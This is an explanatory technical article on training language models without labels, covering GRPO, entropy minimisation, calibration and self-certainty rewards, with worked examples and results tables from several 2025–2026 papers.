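# Training language models without labels: entropy minimisation, mutual predictability and internal coherence

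## How a model can be trained without labels

Label-free training improves a language model with a signal computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without outside feedback. A language model is a neural network that first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Most later training relies on outside feedback, such as a person who picks the better of two replies, a list of correct answers, or a program that runs test cases.

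Measuring a model's confidence, or the coherence of its answers, adds no new facts about the world. Models trained on such a measurement still often score much higher on mathematics tests, at least for a while, though some of them later get much worse. The outcome depends largely on whether the more confident or coherent answers are also more likely to be correct.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for training without labels. Human supervision is expensive, and reliable answers may become hard to obtain once models match or pass human experts in specialised fields. A grader who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one will reward whatever looks right. Labels already contain many errors, even on material that people can check. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), about 20 per cent of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset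 in which trained annotators marked the steps of mathematical solutions.

### Prediction, fine-tuning and reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

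A base model has had only the first stage of training, which raises the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next in the training text. It can continue a page of algebra, but it has not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples that people have selected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and a reward function scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring rollouts more probable.

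Most of the experiments on reasoning use an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question, takes their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each rollout an advantage:

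$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update.

Suppose one of four rollouts reaches the correct answer and the other three reach the same wrong one. Scoring them against an answer key gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so it also works if the most frequent answer is rewarded instead of the one in the key. Each wrong rollout then gets +0.58 and the correct one gets −1.73. If all four rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and the model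 learns nothing from the question, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

GRPO's objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference copy of the model, usually the model as it was at the start of training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 when the current model's is twice the reference model's, and 1.40 when it is ten times as high.

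Experimenters choose how heavily to weight the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied the penalty by 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and 16 rollouts, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the penalty from its label-free variant of GRPO because performance was better without it. That choice matters more when the reward can be wrong, since the penalty is one of the few terms that limit the effect of a bad reward.

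The *DeepSeek-R1* experiments also prompted much of the label-free work. The company DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and rewarded correct final answers and a required layout. The model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This stage used no human-written solutions, only rewards for the model's own answers. The result inspired Zhang and colleagues to train without checking whether answers were correct.

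### Entropy, confidence and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that a model has only four possible next tokens. If it gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first token contributes 0.25 and the other three 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94 nats. With (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) the total is 0.17. The maximum for four tokens, when all are equally likely, is 1.39, and the minimum is zero.

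The entropy of each distribution does not depend on which token is correct. Moving from the first distribution to the second lowers the entropy by the same amount whether the correct token is the first, whose probability rises from 70 to 97 per cent, or the fourth, whose probability falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

Confidence, in the simplest sense, is the probability that a model gives to its leading answer. Calibration is a relation between confidence and accuracy over many questions. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $\hat{P}$ its confidence and $Y$ the truth,

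$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A model can be highly confident and badly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older 5-layer network was less accurate but close to calibrated. Large networks need not be badly calibrated, though. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that later families of image models are both accurate and well calibrated. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example if it gives 50 per cent to each side of every true-or-false question and is right half the time.

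For language models, the definition of calibration needs an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be. Their explanation is that pre-training already penalises miscalibration. A model that is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right 60 per cent of the time could lower its training loss by shifting probability away from its leading answer, and training should produce such an easy improvement. This argument holds only if the model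 can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts answering.

That condition tends to fail when the answer follows a long chain of reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that such reasoning did break calibration, even in base models. Reinforcement learning for instruction-following also broke it. These findings cast doubt on a common justification for label-free rewards, which is that pre-trained models are calibrated well enough to use their own confidence as a training signal. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), for instance, cites several studies as showing this. But in most of the mathematics experiments the model reasons at length before answering, and calibration is least reliable there. A weaker form of the justification can survive, because an overconfident model's more confident answers can still be more accurate. For example, a model might be right 80 per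 cent of the time when it is 95 per cent confident, and 60 per cent of the time when it is 85 per cent confident.

Confidence would be an unsafe training target even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 questions, that answer is right on 700 of them. An answer sampled at random from the model's distribution is right between 49 and 58 per cent of the time, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. Sharpening, which is training that moves all the probability to the leading answer, raises accuracy to 70 per cent without teaching the model anything. It also makes the model certain of 300 wrong answers, so its confidence no longer indicates how likely an answer is to be right.

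### Entropy minimisation before language models

Training on confidence predates its use on reasoning models by about twenty years. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) trained a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They trained it both to fit the labels and to make low-entropy predictions on the unlabelled examples, with a weight $\lambda$ on the entropy term.

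They stated explicitly that unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels without some assumption, and they assumed that the classes are well separated. If each example is represented as a point, each class then forms a dense cloud, with few points in the gap between clouds. A classifier is least certain about points near its boundary, so lowering its entropy on unlabelled points pushes the boundary away from them and into the gap. If the true boundary runs through the gap, the classifier improves. In tests on two artificial classes, the average error was 14.9 per cent with the labelled examples alone, 14.1 with the entropy term added, and 10.4 with every label known.

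Grandvalet and Bengio also built a case where the assumption fails because the true boundary cuts through the middle of each cloud. A rival method that modelled the clouds directly got steadily worse as unlabelled data was added. Their method did not, because cross-validation, which tries out settings on held-out labelled examples, set $\lambda$ close to zero and effectively switched off the entropy term. This safeguard requires labels, and a method with no labels at all has no equivalent.

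*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) reached the same objective more simply, by taking the class with the highest predicted probability for each unlabelled example and training on it as if it were the true label. Lee recomputed these pseudo-labels at every update and gradually increased their weight, since early ones are less reliable. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with 600 labelled examples, the error fell from 8.57 to 5.03 per cent. Training a model on its own top choice pushes its probabilities towards zero or one, so Lee described the method as equivalent to minimising entropy. He justified it by the same assumption, that class boundaries should run through sparse regions of the data.

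Both methods kept some labelled examples in the training. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used none in the adaptation stage. It took a trained image classifier, showed it images of an unfamiliar kind, and adjusted it to lower the entropy of its predictions, because the researchers had observed that predictions with lower entropy were more often right. For a single image, this objective has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class already rated most likely. They therefore optimised over batches of images and changed only certain scaling and shifting parameters, less than 1 per cent of the total. On a benchmark of corrupted photographs, the error was 44.0 per cent, against 49.9 for a baseline that only re-estimated the network's normalisation statistics.

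Their digit experiments bear more directly on language models. A classifier trained on photographed house numbers had an error of 18.2 per cent on handwritten digits, and one pass of entropy minimisation reduced it to 10.0 per cent. A classifier trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3 per cent on house numbers, and the same method raised it to 79.8 per cent. The objective was the same in both cases, but the second classifier was right far less often to begin with.

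### Three families of objective

Open-ended answers have no fixed list of classes, so the picture of classes as clouds separated by gaps does not directly apply. Label-free methods for language models instead rely on other assumptions about what correct answers look like from inside the model. These methods fall into three families according to what they measure.

The first type of reward measures the model's confidence within one output. It might favour low average token entropy across the output, or high self-certainty, which is the average divergence of the next-token distribution from a uniform one. He et al. call these rewards certainty-based. They need only the model's probabilities, so a researcher can compute them for any text, including an essay or a program.

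Methods in the second family, which He and colleagues call ensemble-based, base the reward on agreement among several outputs to one question. The simplest version is the majority-vote reward from the four-rollout example. It relies on the assumption that independent attempts are more likely to agree on the right answer than on any particular wrong one. Voting requires answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics but not many other tasks. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction between families and warns that rewards computed within a single reasoning path risk reinforcing confident errors. Voting carries the same risk whenever the most common answer is wrong.

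Methods in the third family compare labels across different questions. One test is logical consistency, since "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Another is mutual predictability, which measures how probable the model considers each label when it is shown all the others. These methods usually produce pseudo-labels, on which researchers can then fine-tune a model in the ordinary way. They can reveal an error on one question when it conflicts with the answers to others, which the first two families cannot detect. However, a consistent set of false labels would still pass. For example, reversing every verdict in a consistent list of comparisons creates no contradictions.

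### The benchmarks

Nearly all the experiments use tasks that already have golden labels, which the researchers withhold from training and use only for scoring. They therefore test whether label-free training can save the cost of labels. Whether it would work on problems that nobody can mark is an extrapolation. Six benchmarks recur:

- **GSM8K**: arithmetic word problems at primary-school level, each with a numerical answer.
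- **MATH500**: 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of school competition mathematics.
- **AMC**: problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, often the 2023 edition (AMC23).
- **AIME**: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the harder round that follows the AMC, with whole-number answers. A year's edition has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points.
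- **TruthfulQA**: questions for which a popular misconception suggests a false answer.
- **Alpaca**: requests to an assistant, each with two candidate responses, where the task is to pick the better one.

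## Rewarding low token entropy

In May 2025, three groups reported that language models got better at mathematics when trained only to be more certain of what they wrote. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and an adjustment made while the model is answering. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning and called their method RENT. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained on a single question. All three groups assumed, as earlier work on image classifiers had, that a reasonably capable model is more often right when it is more confident.

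### Two ways to score an answer

An entropy reward can use the whole next-token distribution at each position, or only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the token-level reward is minus the mean entropy per position:

$$r_{\text{token}}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

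The trajectory-level reward is the mean log-probability of the tokens produced:

$$r_{\text{traj}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. Both rewards are at most zero and reach zero only if the model is certain at every position.

The distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94 nats. A position with this distribution adds −0.94 to the token-level sum, whichever token the model samples. It adds −0.36 to the trajectory-level sum if the model samples the most likely token, and −2.30 if it samples one of the others. The trajectory-level contribution also averages −0.94 over many draws, so the trajectory-level reward is a noisier estimate of the same quantity.

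RENT uses the token-level formula as written above. Agarwal and colleagues tried both rewards as sums, without dividing by the length of the answer. Later comparisons often divide by length. For example, *No Free Lunch* (2025), which compares several of these rewards, adds the factor $1/|y|$ to Agarwal and colleagues' trajectory-level formula. This division changes which answers get the highest reward.

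### Repetition and brevity

Suppose a model produces three answers to the same question. The first is a bare guess of two tokens, each with probability 0.7. The second is a worked solution of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9. The third is the same worked solution followed by 90 tokens of repeated text, each with probability 0.99. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model assigns a high probability to repeating it.

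| Answer | Mean log-probability | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bare guess | −0.357 | 0.49 |
| Worked solution | −0.105 | 0.35 |
| Worked solution plus repetition | −0.020 | 0.14 |

Averaging ranks the repetitive answer first because its 90 padding tokens, which add nothing to the solution, dilute the less certain steps. Mean entropy has the same weakness. For example, adding 90 positions at 0.05 nats to ten positions at 0.5 nats lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.095 nats.

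Multiplying the probabilities reverses the order, because each extra token with a probability below 1 makes the product smaller. The two-token guess therefore ranks first. The summed rewards of Agarwal and colleagues also tend to favour shorter answers, since the sum of the log-probabilities is the logarithm of the product.

He and colleagues explain two kinds of failure in this way, and saw both when training ran for long enough. They suggest that a geometric mean would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, but its logarithm is exactly the mean log-probability, so this correction brings back the incentive to repeat. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes one run with the trajectory-level reward that ended in degenerate outputs of the maximum length.

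The incentive to repeat may not affect training at first, because a model learns only from the answers it samples, and few early answers are repetitive. *PEAR* (2025), a study of how to shorten the output of reasoning models, found that mean entropy tends to be higher in longer responses. A reward for low mean entropy could therefore shorten ordinary answers at first and favour padding later, if the model samples it.

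### How the gradients differ

The two rewards also change the model in different ways. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed number attached to a finished answer. The update multiplies it by $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the change in the model's parameters that makes the whole answer more probable. Leaving out the division by length, and writing $H_t$ for the entropy at position $t$, the gradients are:

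$$\text{token-level:} \quad -\Big(\sum_t H_t\Big) \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

$$\text{trajectory-level:} \quad \log \pi(y \mid x) \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The two rewards differ, for example, when each answer is a single token drawn from the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). With the token-level reward, every answer receives −0.94, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With the trajectory-level reward, a group with three copies of the most likely token and one other token receives −0.36 three times and −2.30 once. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, the same as a majority vote would give.

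The token-level reward makes a token more or less likely only through the entropy of the positions after it. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a solution by factoring or by substitution, and the mean entropy over the rest of the answer is 0.2 nats after factoring and 0.6 after substitution. Training will then make factoring more common, whether or not it leads to the right answer.

The fine-tuning method of Agarwal and colleagues, EM-FT, uses no reward. The model writes an answer, and the update directly lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, using the gradient $\sum_t \nabla H_t$. Lowering the entropy $H$ of one distribution raises the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of every token whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the logits of the rest. For (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) the threshold is 0.39, so only the logit of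 the first token rises.

The full gradient of the model's entropy has two terms, one supplied by EM-FT and the other by the token-level reward. EM-FT lowers the entropy of the next-token distributions along the output that the model sampled. The token-level reward makes the model more likely to sample outputs along which those distributions already have low entropy. The trajectory-level gradient has both effects on average, but it is noisier.

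### Results against training with labels

For mathematics, Agarwal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model that Alibaba had trained on a large amount of mathematical text. They used 35,000 questions from NuminaMath, a collection of competition and school problems. For programming, they used 25,000 questions and a version of the same model already trained on worked reasoning examples.

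The reinforcement-learning runs sampled four rollouts per question and used a weak KL penalty (weight 0.001). For comparison, the researchers trained on the same questions with labels, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group.

The mathematics column below gives the average score across MATH500, AMC, three years of AIME, Minerva (272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics) and OlympiadBench (674 olympiad-level problems). LeetCode and LiveCodeBench are sets of programming problems, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

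| Training | Labels? | Mathematics | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 25.7 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Trajectory-level reward | No | 41.6 | 31.1 | 21.7 |
| Token-level reward | No | 42.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 |
| Agreement among rollouts | No | 40.7 | – | – |

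On mathematics, every label-free method recovered most of the improvement from training with labels. EM-FT did so with one sampled answer per question and about a thirteenth of the computation of the reinforcement-learning runs. The gaps between the best methods are too small to rank them. On AIME, for instance, RLOO scored 23.3 per cent and the token-level reward scored 18.9, a difference of four problems out of 90.

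The methods differ more on programming. EM-FT lowered the LiveCodeBench score slightly, while the token-level reward raised it by six points. Agarwal and colleagues credit the difference to the design of the reward. They also suggest that EM-FT failed because LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, which may differ from the model's pre-training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the reinforcement-learning runs faced the same new problems and improved. It could also matter that reinforcement learning compares several attempts, whereas EM-FT sharpens the model's predictions on a single sampled attempt.

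In the comparison with labelled training, even the label-free runs used labels to decide when to stop. All the runs stopped early according to accuracy on a validation set, EM-FT after 40 steps and the reinforcement-learning runs after 100. This use of labels, which did not enter the label-free updates, was a safeguard of the same kind as Grandvalet and Bengio's cross-validation.

### Lowering entropy without training

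The third method, EM-INF, does not change the model's parameters. At each position, it adjusts the model's logits with 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent to lower the entropy of the next-token distribution, then samples a token from it. The adjustment stops once the entropy reaches a floor, which worked best between 0.1 and 0.5 nats. Without a floor, the method would approach greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

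EM-INF never changes which token is most likely, but Agarwal and colleagues proved that it can change the order of the other tokens when entropy is high. Lowering the temperature makes the distribution more peaked but keeps all the tokens in the same order.

In the best-known result, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its score on complete problems in SciCode, a benchmark of research programming tasks, from 4.6 to 10.7 per cent. GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI, scored 9.2 per cent. The test had 65 complete problems, so the Qwen model went from solving three to solving seven, and GPT-4o solved six. On the easier subproblems, the Qwen model's gain was smaller, from 25.4 to 27.1 per cent, and GPT-4o remained well ahead at 35.4 per cent.

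A simpler baseline, adaptive temperature, did about as well. It lowers the temperature at each position until the entropy has fallen by a chosen fraction. The mathematics average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 40.5 to 42.0 with EM-INF and to 43.3 with adaptive temperature. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 19.6 to 21.7 and 23.1 respectively. So EM-INF's distinctive feature, reordering less likely tokens, did not help in these two cases, but EM-INF did better than adaptive temperature for the Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

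Lower entropy also makes repeated attempts more alike. Combining EM-INF with a vote among several answers helped less as the number of answers grew, because voting depends on varied attempts.

### Where confidence was a poor guide

Agarwal and colleagues tested two cases in which they expected their assumption to be weaker. In the first, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same mathematics questions. RLOO with labels raised its average score over the five benchmarks from 19.6 to 25.6, while the label-free methods raised it only to between 19.9 and 20.5. On Minerva, the label-free methods lowered the score from 22.4 to between 18.4 and 19.1, while RLOO raised it to 26.8.

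The labelled run shows that Llama could learn something from these questions, so the problem was the training signal. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviours that Qwen models have, which would make its confidence less reliable. They did not measure that reliability directly, for example by checking whether Llama's low-entropy answers were right less often than Qwen's.

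In the second case, a task about people's values, the model reads 52 statements that reflect one person's survey answers and picks which new statement fits the same person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 65.9 per cent correctly before training and between 66.0 and 66.3 per cent after label-free training on about 70,000 prompts. A model may be very sure of what a typical respondent would think, but the task depends on how a particular person differs from the typical one, and making the model surer of its first impression doesn't help it find those differences.

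### Which tokens matter

RENT applied the mean-entropy reward more widely. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen and Mistral models of several sizes and reported gains on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC, AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Including Mistral is useful because a result that appeared only in Qwen models could reflect something peculiar to how Alibaba trained them.

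They also found that low entropy correlated with accuracy most strongly for tokens near the end of a response, especially those of the final answer, and only weakly for tokens near the beginning. This makes sense, because much of the uncertainty early in a response is about wording. Whether a solution opens with "First" or "We start" has little to do with whether it is correct, but uncertainty between 7 and 9 in the final line probably matters.

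The reward does not use this pattern, because it weights all token positions equally. If the final answer is three tokens of a 500-token response, it receives 0.6 per cent of the weight. Nearly all of the reward comes from the reasoning before the answer, where entropy is a weaker sign of correctness.

Low token entropy is only a weak sign that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. *ExTra* (2026) tested what best predicted success in 600 partial solutions to hard problems. Mean token entropy beat 20 other measures, including some that had access to the correct answer, but its correlation with success was only −0.229. Lower-entropy solutions tended to be better, but many were still bad, and many high-entropy ones were good.

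*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, at successive steps of reasoning. When confidence was based on token log-probabilities, the error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This is compatible with RENT's finding about the last tokens, because even a badly overconfident model can be somewhat less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and RENT's correlation depends only on that difference.

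### Training on one unlabelled question

Gao and colleagues, at the company Ubiquant, trained a model on a single question. Their loss is the mean entropy over the tokens of each sampled answer, and they differentiate it directly, as EM-FT does. Training ran for 10 steps with a batch size of 64, so it used about 640 of the model's own answers to that question.

The training uses no labels, but choosing the question requires an answer key. For each candidate question, the researchers sampled several answers, marked them right or wrong, and picked the question whose marks varied most. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails and largest when it succeeds half the time. They reasoned that the model spreads its probability over different solutions to such a question, so there is entropy to remove.

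One question that met the criterion asks for the wind speed that puts 32 pounds of pressure on 4 square feet of sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed, and is 4 pounds on 2 square feet at 8 miles per hour. The correct speed is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7 miles per hour, but the dataset gives 12.8. This error doesn't affect training, which never uses the answer. It could distort the selection of questions, because a correct answer of 12.7 would be marked wrong if it had to match the dataset's answer exactly.

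The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.3 to 56.0. Gao and colleagues compare this with 55.9 for Prime-Zero-7B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on 230,000 examples. The next table adds a logic benchmark and a programming benchmark, and compares training on the single question with entropy minimisation on a larger set.

| Starting model | Before | One question | Many questions |
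|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 32.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3 | 44.5 | 48.2 |

Only one model showed the large gain. Qwen2.5-7B improved by less than six points. Llama improved by about one point overall, as a rise on AMC23 (25.6 to 37.8) offset a fall on MATH500 (49.0 to 42.6). The instruction-tuned Qwen model lost half a point, and SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already been through reinforcement learning with an answer key, lost almost five. In a separate test of training order, entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning steadily lowered scores, while reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation raised them.

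These figures are also closer to best cases than to typical ones. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments with 16 random seeds and found that average scores could differ by a factor of two between runs with identical settings. When they compared starting models, they reported peak performance. Finding the peak requires labelled benchmarks, so a user without labels who ran the method once could get considerably worse results.

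To find out what the training had changed, the researchers pooled the logits from all positions in answers to 20 questions and measured their skewness. Positive skewness means a long tail of high values. Entropy minimisation increased the skewness, while reinforcement learning with labels reduced it. They interpret the increase as a further boost to tokens that the model already favoured. They attribute the decrease to training with labels, which lowers the logits of some favoured tokens that lead to wrong answers.

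The skewness of the pooled logits is indirect evidence, because adding the same number to every logit at one position can change it without changing any of the probabilities there. A test with sampling temperature supports their interpretation more directly. Raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more likely to be sampled, consistently hurt the models trained to minimise entropy and often helped those trained with labels. One would expect this if entropy minimisation had mainly raised the probability of the tokens each model already favoured.

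The mathematics scores peaked around step 10 and then declined, although the entropy loss kept falling. Gao and colleagues concluded that the method reshapes the model's existing distribution and teaches it nothing new, and they attributed the decline to overconfidence. They listed instability and sensitivity to settings as open problems and proposed work on early-stopping rules.

A later version of the paper, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses the concern that Qwen models' training data might have included the test problems. The researchers pre-trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on strictly decontaminated data and still reported substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming after training it on one question for about ten steps. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

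It is harder to say how much of the original gains came from rewarding low entropy. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8 per cent on MATH500 in the evaluation by Agarwal and colleagues and 53.0 per cent in the one by Gao and colleagues, so the testing method alone can shift the baseline by nine points. Rewarding high entropy has also raised scores. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* set out to explain an earlier finding that a smaller Qwen model gained 27.4 points on MATH500 from such training.

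## Rewarding self-certainty: the Intuitor experiments

Self-certainty is an alternative to entropy for measuring how sure a model is of its next token. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used it as a reward in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. Their method, Intuitor, runs GRPO but scores each answer by its self-certainty instead of comparing it with an answer key. They reported that Intuitor came close to GRPO with true answers on mathematics and did better than it on programming, and that Intuitor stayed stable in tests where a reward for low entropy ruined the model.

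### How self-certainty differs from entropy

Let $U$ be the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The self-certainty of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the average KL divergence from $U$ to the model's next-token distribution:

$$\text{SC}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{V} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log (V p_j)$$

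It is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it grows without limit as the probability of any token approaches zero. Entropy weights the log-probability of each token by the token's own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, so it depends strongly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. Two distributions over four tokens show the difference:

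| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| (0.76, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08) | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The two distributions have nearly equal entropy, but the first has more than twice the self-certainty of the second because it gives almost no probability to two of the four tokens. Its self-certainty is higher even though it splits nearly all its probability evenly between the other two.

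In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the leading token has almost no direct weight in self-certainty. If its probability rises from 0.98 to 0.99 and the probability of every other token halves, self-certainty increases by about 0.69 nats, the logarithm of 2. If the leading token then rises to 0.995 and the others halve again, self-certainty increases by another 0.69 nats. Self-certainty can therefore keep rising long after entropy has almost reached zero.

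*No Free Lunch* derives what happens when training directly increases the self-certainty of a single distribution. The update raises the logit of every token with a probability above $1/V$, whereas minimising entropy raises only those above $e^{-H}$. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.31, so maximising self-certainty raises the first two logits and minimising entropy raises only the first. The derivation also shows that maximising self-certainty still lowers entropy. The derivation doesn't quite describe Intuitor, which treats self-certainty as a fixed score for a finished answer, but entropy also fell steadily in the paper's experiments with the self-certainty reward.

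### From choosing answers to training on them

Self-certainty began as a way to choose among a model's responses. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sample 64 responses to each of a set of MATH problems. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity, which ranks responses in the same order as mean log-probability, did not separate the two groups clearly and tended to favour responses that contained no answer.

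On mathematics problems with clear final answers, however, choosing the most self-certain response was less accurate than taking a majority vote. Kang and colleagues warned that a few responses with spuriously high scores can skew the choice, and got better results by giving more votes to responses with higher self-certainty.

Such responses matter more in training than in selection, because rewarding a bad answer makes similar answers more common, whereas selecting one leaves the model unchanged. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that using a selection score as a reward assumes the score stays useful while the model changes.

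### Results against training with true answers

For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven rollouts per problem, so one pass through the data took 58 updates. They ran GRPO with the answer key under the same settings. They later added larger Qwen models, an instruction-tuned Llama, and OLMo-2, whose training data is public.

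Each cell below gives the percentage scores before training, after GRPO with true answers, and after Intuitor. In CRUXEval-O, a model predicts the output of a short Python function.

| Starting model | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 74.7 / 71.1 | 9.0 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 5.6 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 32.8 / 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 / 82.6 / 79.2 | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6 |
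| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 / 82.9 / 87.3 | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4 |
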